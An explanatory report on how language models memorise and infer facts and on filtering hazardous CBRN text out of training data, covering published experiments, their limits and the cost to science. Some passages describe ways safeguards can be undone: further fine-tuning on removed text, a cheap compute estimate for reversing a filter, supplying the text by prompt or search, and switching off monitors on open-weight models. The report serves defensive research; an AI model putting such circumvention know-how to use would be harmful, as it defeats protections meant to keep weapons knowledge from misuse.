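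When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, models stored only a twentieth as much from facts that appeared 100 times, and even 1,000 appearances did not quite make up the loss. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address labels an encyclopedia article, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The quality filters that developers apply to web pages probably also make it easier for a model to learn the rarer facts in the pages that remain.

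In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so writing one down took 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits a sequence would take using the model's predictions, and counted the saving as the amount the model had stored. The total saving grew as they added sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

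Later estimates are lower. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a version of this method to invented people, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained models on random labels.

| Measurement | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact met 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact met 100 times | 1 |
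| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *Linger and Lose* | Details of invented people | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |

The result depends on the task and the training. Most of these models were also tiny, with 50 million parameters or fewer in the last three studies, so applying the numbers to a commercial chatbot is an extrapolation.

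Even by the highest estimates, a model can't store most of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training data at about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. That is presumably a compressed size, since 15 trillion tokens would take up about 60 terabytes as plain text. Spread evenly, the model's capacity is one bit for every 520 tokens, or one yes-or-no answer per printed page. The same parameters also have to hold what the model learns about grammar, arithmetic and programming.

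Facts take up much less space than the text that states them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. So a model probably won't lack the space to learn a small technical subject. If it fails to learn the subject, the more likely reason is that the training data covered it too rarely or in too few forms.

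### Text, facts and skills

A model that has memorised the collector's page can recite it, and one that has learned the fact can say in its own words that a worn tooth causes the bars. A model with enough skill in mechanics may be able to infer the cause without having memorised the page or learned the fact. People use the word "knows" for all three, but each depends on the corpus in a different way.

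Most of the passages that models recite, such as software licences and famous speeches, appear many times in their training data. Morris and colleagues tested models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it could complete the passage. Models trained on very little text could complete every passage, but models trained on a lot of text completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from a general ability to predict text. If a chatbot reproduces a sentence or two from a sensitive document, that alone doesn't prove the document was in its training data.

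A model can also get better at predicting a text without getting better at recalling the facts in it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers gave a trained model with a billion parameters 100 more passes through a set of documents. Its predictions of the documents improved and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Developers therefore can't add specialist knowledge to a finished model simply by repeating the documents many times.

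Skills such as balancing a chemical equation or following a laboratory protocol come from a huge number of documents, most of them harmless, so deleting any one document makes no difference. Skills also take up less space in a model as training methods improve. Li cites an estimate that the smallest model able to reach a given level of general ability halves in size about every three and a half months. But when he compared 100 open-weight models by release date, he found no sign that newer models recalled more rare facts than older ones of the same size. He thinks this is because a model can learn a compact general method for reasoning but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a club was founded, in full. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but the number of models makes the pattern fairly convincing.

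If he is right, a model small enough to run on a laptop could become good at interpreting a protocol while recalling few of the field's rare facts. A search tool or an uploaded file could supply those facts. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model working from memory was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were common in its training data as on those whose answers were rare. The gap was narrower when the model could read a relevant passage first. Limits on what a model can store are therefore less reassuring when the model can search.

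### Facts that no document states

*Out-of-context reasoning* is reaching a conclusion through reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's written answer. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Many documents give her birth year as 1989, and others list Camilo José Cela as that year's winner. A model that answers "Cela" straight away may have combined these two facts, even if no document mentions both people.

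*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports the best-known experiments on whether a model could recover a dangerous fact from scattered hints after a developer had deleted every explicit statement of it. The researchers used harmless facts in place of dangerous ones. In one experiment, they gave Paris and four other cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from known places. No statement identified the city behind a code name. The known places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained small errors so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

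When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food people eat in the city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right dish a probability of 57 per cent. The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model or letting it write out its reasoning, and it essentially failed. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the cities during training rather than when it answered.

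In another experiment, the model was given only the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions, and could then write the rule for most of them, including *x* + 883. It did badly with more complicated rules, and was only 6 percentage points better than the baseline at applying one learned function after another. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, it identified the pair more often than chance but was usually wrong. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in all four experiments that included both.

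These results do not show that a model could recover a deleted weapons fact. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to recognise it under another name. It also trained on thousands of statements written for the experiment, whereas hints in a real corpus would be scattered among irrelevant documents. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

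Models can also fail to combine two facts that they know separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts. The models could not connect the two facts without writing out the intermediate step, but could sometimes connect an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly but does not use it in later stages of its calculation. The weakness may not be permanent. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes it to the form in which fine-tuning stores a new fact, and reports that the model combined facts stored in a different form more often than it combined facts it already knew.

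Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, avoid much of this difficulty. A model that writes down Swift's birth year can use it in the next step. Writing out steps does not help with every kind of inference. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer the hidden rules of four games from examples, and reasoning models did consistently worse than non-reasoning models on the unusual rules. An early mistake tended to carry through the later steps. The examples were in the prompt, so the study does not show how well a reasoning model would identify City 50337 from its training data, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

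Even if a developer removes the documents that state a fact from a corpus, the city experiment suggests that a model might still learn it in training without anyone noticing. A reasoning model might instead work out the fact while answering, from ordinary facts that no one would have thought to delete. The second route seems more likely with current models, since it requires only facts they recall well and steps they can write down.

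### Plausible mistakes

The process that lets a model infer an unstated fact can also produce a false one. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both come from the same mechanism, in which the model draws conclusions by associating concepts. For example, a model may have learned that most looms of a certain period had iron gears. It may then state that a particular mill's loom from that period had iron gears, and sound just as confident if they were actually brass.

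A model that knows little about a subject usually answers anyway. Smith and colleagues made 912 requests for references, many on topics where the models had little to recall. All but two requests produced citations; one was refused and one returned nothing. The instruction to supply only a list probably discouraged models from expressing uncertainty. Citation quality declined gradually as topics became rarer or models smaller, and the weakest models invented references in perfect academic format. Li gives a similar example from May 2024, when GPT-4o knew that a Chinese university ran a certain hacking contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. Someone who had never heard of the contest would have found both lists equally convincing.

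Partly right answers are the hardest for a novice to judge. If a model gives the mill's owner the right cause and the right part but the wrong number of gear teeth, the accurate details make her more likely to trust the number. She may not notice the error until the new gear doesn't fit, and even then she may blame her own workmanship.

She could ask a second model, but it might repeat the error. Li found that related models give the same wrong answers to questions about rare facts so often that he could use the shared mistakes to identify models with a common origin. Different developers' corpora also have similar gaps. When Kandpal and colleagues compared five, facts that were rare in one were nearly always rare in the others. Looking up the answer in a reliable source is a better check, if she can find one and understand it.

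These errors make a model less useful to someone attempting something dangerous, but they are an unreliable safeguard. They are most common with rare facts and become less common as models grow or gain access to search. People can also benefit from advice that is sometimes wrong, as the novices in the computer-based biology study did.

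## Filtering hazardous text before training

A fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it, so a developer can reduce what a model knows about weapons by removing most of the relevant documents before training, a method called pretraining data filtering. With most other safeguards, the developer trains a finished model to refuse certain requests or runs a second program that blocks dangerous answers. The knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and a determined user may be able to extract it. If filtering works, the model doesn't learn the information, so even someone who can modify the weights can't extract it.

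In August 2025, two groups, one at Anthropic and the other mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published detailed experiments on filtering CBRN-related text. Both reported that filtered models had less knowledge of the subject and were about as capable otherwise. Researchers still disagree about how much protection filtering provides and how much it harms legitimate science.

### How a filter works

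Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about repairing looms. It first has to decide which text to remove. The collector's page about the worn gear clearly counts. It is less clear whether to remove a museum's history of weaving that mentions the same fault in passing, or an engineering textbook that explains gears without mentioning looms.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic's account of its experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a written set of rules, which they call a constitution, to decide what counted as hazardous text about CBRN weapons. O'Brien and colleagues avoided making that decision themselves by targeting whatever helps a model answer the biology questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark. WMDP tests related but fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy, because testing the hazardous knowledge itself would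 be unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a developer filtering data for a real product would have to decide the dual-use cases they had left aside.

The developer next needs examples already labelled hazardous or harmless to train a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 research papers that the benchmark's creators had selected as relevant and 66,360 papers on general biology. But a web corpus also contains news articles, lecture transcripts and exam questions, and a classifier trained only on journal papers may not recognise the same facts in another form. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages.

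The classifier gives every document in the corpus a score, and the developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

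Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, with the same design and amount of data. Without the second model, a low score on hazardous questions might only show that the first was small or poorly trained. Training a commercial model twice would be extremely expensive, so almost all published research on filtering uses much smaller models.

### Why rare subjects are hard to filter

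Suppose the corpus has 400 million documents and 40,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are about loom repair. The developer's classifier catches 95 per cent of the loom documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If half the documents in a test set are about loom repair, 99 per cent of the classifier's flags will be correct.

On the corpus, it flags 38,000 loom pages and about 4 million other pages. The developer loses 105 harmless documents for every loom page it removes, and precision is below 1 per cent. The classifier is no worse than it was in the test, but it now has 10,000 times as many harmless pages as loom pages on which to make mistakes. In general,

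precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of documents that are on target, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flags. When the target is very rare, making it ten times rarer means losing about ten times as many harmless documents for each one caught.

Four million documents are only 1 per cent of this corpus, but the classifier's mistakes are concentrated in certain subjects. It will rarely flag a recipe, but it will often flag pages about knitting machines, gear cutting and the history of textiles. The model could lose a good part of the training text on those subjects even though the corpus hardly shrinks.

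If the developer raised the threshold, the classifier might wrongly flag only one harmless page in 10,000 but catch only 60 per cent of the loom pages. It would then remove about 40,000 harmless pages, far fewer than before, but leave 16,000 loom pages in the corpus. That may be enough to teach a model the most commonly repeated facts about looms.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove CBRN information from the training data of Anthropic's models. They wrote of six classification methods and described five, two of which they built in two versions:

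| Method | How it identifies a harmful document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples |
| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the document and applies a constitution |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
| FastText | A very simple classifier looks at words and pairs of words |
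| Named entities | Software measures how densely the document uses names from a list |

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless examples by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it that hadn't been trained to refuse produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On this synthetic text, the prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which required too much computing to read a whole corpus, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for that and tried adding the prompted one as a second step.

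Adding the prompted classifier, which had scored highest on the synthetic test, made the filter worse. Models trained on the output of the two-step filter did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A chatbot's answer to an exam question is short and stays on one subject, while a web page may contain one relevant paragraph among unrelated material. The experiment did not use the prompted classifier as a filter on its own, so the classifier may have failed only in this combination. Even so, a high score on synthetic text is evidently a poor predictor of whether a filter will work on a real corpus.

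The fine-tuned classifier alone worked better. At the threshold the researchers selected, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33 per cent "relative" reduction. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above, so the filter removed about a third of the advantage over guessing.

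The filtered model's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower. If both models guessed whenever they lacked an answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in a hundred without guessing, and the filtered model about 8. Because the unfiltered model could answer so few, it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results varied erratically with the threshold. Filtering too aggressively mainly harmed chemistry and biology, as the base-rate arithmetic would suggest. They did not test how much of the lost knowledge someone could restore by fine-tuning the model or supplying information in the prompt.

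### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested both in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They built a filter with two stages. The first uses very little computing to search every document for 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from the on-target papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining corpus, pass without further checks. A classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove.

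The "strong" filter skips the second stage and removes every document that contains two listed terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. The list includes ordinary scientific terms such as "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the filter would remove a newspaper article that used both. In a test where roughly a third of the documents were targets for removal, the list caught 98 per cent of the targets, and 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. That second figure must have been much lower on the pretraining corpus, because targets are far rarer there.

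Another version of the filter gives some idea of the excess. It used both stages and removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on target, which came to 0.94 per cent of the pretraining corpus. The strong filter removed about nine times as many. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little because they cared more about missing target documents than about losing harmless ones.

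The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested the models' biological knowledge in two ways. The first was an ordinary multiple-choice test that excluded the WMDP questions other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model never saw the options together, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on both.

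| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list (the strong filter) | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | List, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List, then classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

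The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were not shown. On multiple choice they still scored roughly 10 points above guessing, perhaps because the options contain clues. By Anthropic's formula, the strong filter removed 42 per cent of the advantage over guessing on multiple choice, and the version in the next row removed half. The two groups used different questions and models, so the comparison is rough, but it makes their results look more alike than the descriptions "33 per cent" and "near-total ignorance" do.

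The results for the four filters differ by only a few points, and repeating the training might have produced a different order. General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent. The versions that used the classifier in annealing replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the amount of science in the mix about the same.

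Even with both stages applied to the whole corpus, filtering, including building the classifier, required 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model.

The filtered models' resistance to tampering attracted the most attention. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo the safeguards that developers add to an open-weight model after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, and the models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best post-training safeguards. Harmless further training, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents, quickly weakened the post-training safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

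The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the subject, hoping it would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had a language model rewrite the on-target papers with errors, then added the results to the annealing mix. This suppressed the knowledge no better than filtering did, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

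Filtering has not worked for every unwanted behaviour. Earlier experiments found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for technical facts because they come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive.

Commercial developers filter too, but they publish much less about it. OpenAI stated in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of their pretraining data, reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. It did not release an unfiltered version, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the filter made. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the large developers that mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what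 they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

### Removing passages instead of documents

A long document may contain only one hazardous sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model can read the unwanted tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces each unwanted token.

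Researchers who could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities tested filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At every size, removing individual tokens from the training data reduced medical knowledge more than removing whole documents did. It also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

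Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained with blank markers predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the ratio was about one-thirtieth. These ratios can make the difference in skill look larger than it is, because models improve very quickly at the start of training and slowly later on. The exam results are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology and none in other sciences.

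Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a tool that identifies which internal features of a language model respond to medical text. They then trained a small classifier on those labels, but its output differed from them on about 11 per cent of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, the filter quickly became less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and removing much more text, but this made the models worse at everything else.

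Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made models easier to control, although a model might be expected to have trouble recognising dangerous questions about a subject it has never seen. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think that a filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, a developer could not easily make it answer some questions within the removed subject and refuse others. Consistent with this, the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

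Medicine is also easier to filter than weapons in one respect, because it is a large subject with plenty of labelled text and makes up a sizeable share of the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used. The loom developer's arithmetic would apply to a filter for a much rarer subject, although each mistake would remove a few words instead of a whole document.

### Putting knowledge in removable parts

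Both kinds of filter discard text that some users legitimately need. A developer that used filtering to make separate models for the public, virologists and nuclear engineers would have to train each from scratch on a different corpus. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get all three from one training run.

Developers can add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time, and the other modules are switched off. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned from those papers.

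The researchers first tried this on children's stories. With the module for alien encounters switched on, the model predicted stories on that topic almost as well as an ordinary model trained on all the stories. With the module for deadlines switched off, it predicted stories about deadlines only as well as the ordinary model had after 61 per cent of its training. A separate model trained without any deadline stories reached 65 per cent. Both figures are well above zero because a model can learn a great deal about one kind of story from the others. The same is probably true of biology, so a model trained on nothing about dangerous viruses could still learn about them from text about harmless ones.

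Roland and colleagues then trained models on web text, code and general papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering. One training run could replace five, and the modules resisted a small amount of further training about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues used only half a million tokens for that test, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues did, so it is weaker evidence that the modules would resist a serious attempt at retraining.

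The method is also less affected by labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related technique that reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. The researchers found that unlabelled text on the subject still changed mainly the reserved part during training, presumably because the knowledge that text built on was already there. In a separate test on Wikipedia articles, the technique gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping everything else than two filters did. One of those filters also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

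A developer that uses removable modules still has a complete version of the model. It has to delete the sensitive modules before it releases the weights, and a thief who took the complete version would get those modules too.

### When the removed text is easy to find

O'Brien and colleagues point out that ten thousand steps of further training is not much in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used the running times from *Deep Ignorance* to estimate that reversing its filter would take about ten hours on one specialised chip. That would cost around $50, and certainly less than $100. The UK AI Security Institute took part in both studies.

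They calculated this rather than testing it on a language model. They assumed that 10,000 steps would restore all the lost knowledge, but in O'Brien's summary of the experiment, the filtered models improved and still stayed well below the unfiltered one. A complete reversal might therefore cost several times as much, which most organisations could still easily afford.

The more important assumption, which Maiwald and colleagues state themselves, is that a person already has a suitable collection of text on the removed subject. The price covers only the computing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP benchmark and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times the estimated cost of the computing. They expect a collection of truly hazardous text to be even harder to assemble, because it would require expert judgement about what to include. No one has established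 how good such a collection would have to be.

How long a filter's protection lasts therefore depends largely on how hard the removed text is to obtain. If a developer removes the collector's page and thousands like it, anyone can download them again. If it removes service bulletins licensed from the parts dealer, an outsider would have to get them from the dealer. If it removes notes it paid a retired fitter to write, no one else has a copy. Filtering gives the least lasting protection when the removed information is already public. This was the case in Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments on models of proteins, where most of the removed sequences are in public databases.

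Even when every document is public, someone has to find the relevant ones among hundreds of millions and leave out the wrong and useless ones. A developer's filter does much of this searching and sorting, so the documents it removes are in effect a reading list. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the set of documents their filter had removed. The US Energy Department similarly released the Nth Country report without its bibliography.

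A user can also supply the missing text without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right passage to hand. The filtered models did badly from memory, but they could still understand the passage and answered well when given it. A search tool can supply the passage too, and the models people use in 2026 routinely search the web.

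Adding a post-training safeguard to the filtered models made them much less able to use the passages, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack, so they recommend using several safeguards together. They also see a benefit, for a company that keeps its weights private, in a model that can use text it was not trained on. The company could train a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted scientist is using it.

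O'Brien and colleagues answer the objection about search in a footnote. They argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model is likely to add little. This is the public-availability argument again. It holds for the trained mechanic but not for the mill's owner, because a filtered model with a search tool could find the German page she had passed over, translate it and apply it to her loom.

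O'Brien no longer finds the footnote convincing. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025, which did not obviously help people who could already search. He added that although he can write code himself, he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

Rathi and Radford give a different reason to filter the training data of models that can search. A model that lacks the background knowledge has to look up more and write out longer reasoning, which gives a monitoring program more to examine. This helps only while the developer can monitor the model, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can switch the monitor off.

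### The cost to legitimate science

Anthropic reported encouraging results from filtering in 2025, but Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, later explained on X why it had not relied on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about the weapons had a relatively small effect on models' abilities. Removing more had mixed results, and he thought that making a model truly unhelpful with weapons would probably require cutting so much biology and chemistry that it would be far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering what its models retrieved, but did not consider that enough. It prefers classifiers that monitor conversations, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

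Wei has access to much larger models than outside researchers can train, but he gave no figures. O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied by asking how much harmless knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, how sophisticated the filters were, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own work, replacing them with general biology text had prevented most of the damage.

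O'Brien's evidence is also inconclusive. His filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on school and college biology, but the tests were multiple-choice and the models were weak by commercial standards. A virologist who uses a model to plan experiments needs much more than college biology, and much of what she needs is close to what the filter removes. No published experiment has measured how filtering affects that kind of work in a model capable of doing it.

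He suggests serving the two groups separately. A company could train a filtered model for most users, then continue training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal. They found that a model loses most of the unwanted knowledge early in filtered training, so they expect that a developer could restore it at reasonable cost. Removable modules would serve the same purpose. With each of these arrangements, the main difficulty becomes choosing who gets access rather than which documents to remove, and an independent researcher or a scientist in a country with few recognised institutions might have trouble qualifying.

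Whether to filter also depends on how a company releases its model. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it has to monitor what the model does with search results anyway, and the same monitor can catch dangerous answers from memory. Filtering then serves as a backup for when the monitor fails, and the company may reasonably decide that the loss to science outweighs this benefit. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the company can no longer monitor it. O'Brien therefore argues that developers of open-weight models still need to stop them from learning dangerous material, whatever Anthropic decides for Claude.

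He does not think filtering alone achieves this. In the same autumn 2026 comments, he worried that companies were treating it as a complete solution and that he had been too optimistic in his own paper. He wants an open-weight model that cannot learn the removed subject through later training and cannot reason about it when a user supplies the text. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem and doubts that developers can solve it by filtering more aggressively.

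## Controlling the biological datasets that models learn from

Filtering training data gives the least lasting protection when the removed data is public, as it usually is for biological foundation models, which learn mainly from DNA, RNA or protein data instead of human language. Developers also usually release the weights of these models. Some scientists therefore want to restrict the most sensitive data before anyone publishes it.

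### Sequences and measurements

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each of the 20 common amino acids, and write DNA with four letters. Developers can therefore train models on proteins and genomes with much the same methods they use for text. The ESM-2 protein models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence. Evo 2, a DNA model, learns by predicting the next letter of a genome. *The time window before biological AI spreads* puts Evo 2's training data at about 9 trillion letters, from every domain of life.

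Organisms with badly broken proteins tend to die out, so a model trained on natural sequences learns what working proteins look like. It can then estimate whether a change would damage a protein, even though its training data doesn't state what the protein does.

The concern about biological models is that they could help a skilled person design a more dangerous pathogen. They are much smaller than chatbots, which makes them easier to share and modify, but they can't guide a beginner through a failed experiment. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write the main proposal for controlling biological data, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that she was not worried about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude in this context.

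Scientists have spent decades making biological data easy to obtain. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists several large public collections, including GenBank for DNA sequences, the Protein Data Bank for protein shapes, and the Sequence Read Archive, which holds more than 50 petabytes of raw data. Since 2003, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, has pressed scientists to share their results. Its access rules mainly protect the privacy of human volunteers, so a scientist may need permission to study an anonymous volunteer's genome but can usually download a virus's genome without it.

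*Functional data* are measurements of what a protein or virus does, which its sequence alone does not record. Washing powder, for example, contains enzymes that break down stains. An enzyme's sequence is a string of a few hundred letters, while functional data might record that changing one letter made the enzyme work 20 per cent better in cold water. A machine can read the sequence cheaply, but to get the functional data, someone has to make and test an altered enzyme for each change of interest.

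Functional data is scarcer as a result. A blog post on the National Academies report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), notes that good, well-curated datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. It also notes that automated laboratories are doing a growing share of the work of producing this data, so the shortage may not last.

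### Models trained without viruses

Some developers have already left viral data out of their models' training data. The training data for ESM3-open, the open-weight version of the protein model ESM3, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

Both exclusions seem to have had the intended effect. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests without viral proteins in its training data, and Maiwald and colleagues add that its performance on other proteins hardly changed. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how genetic changes affect viruses that infect humans, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have done without the exclusion.

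However, anyone can continue training an open-weight model. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 on genomes of the kind its developers had left out, and it became better at predicting human viruses that were in neither set of training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) also found that further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge in some cases. It used BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well such models predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence, which is how severe a disease a virus causes. The researchers also found signs that the models' internal representations held some dual-use information before any further training, so leaving out the obvious data may not keep all such information out of a model.

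### What filtering did to ESM-2

In a study that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered versions learned from a full public collection of proteins.

Each exclusion included everything in the next narrower one. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, or 4.8 per cent of the entries. The second removed all viral proteins, the third only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest only those from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 per cent of the entries. The false alarms that troubled the loom developer are hardly a problem here, because the database already records which organism each protein came from.

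In one test, researchers had a model rank mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, then compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 in one with 650 million. The researchers found no clear effect in smaller models.

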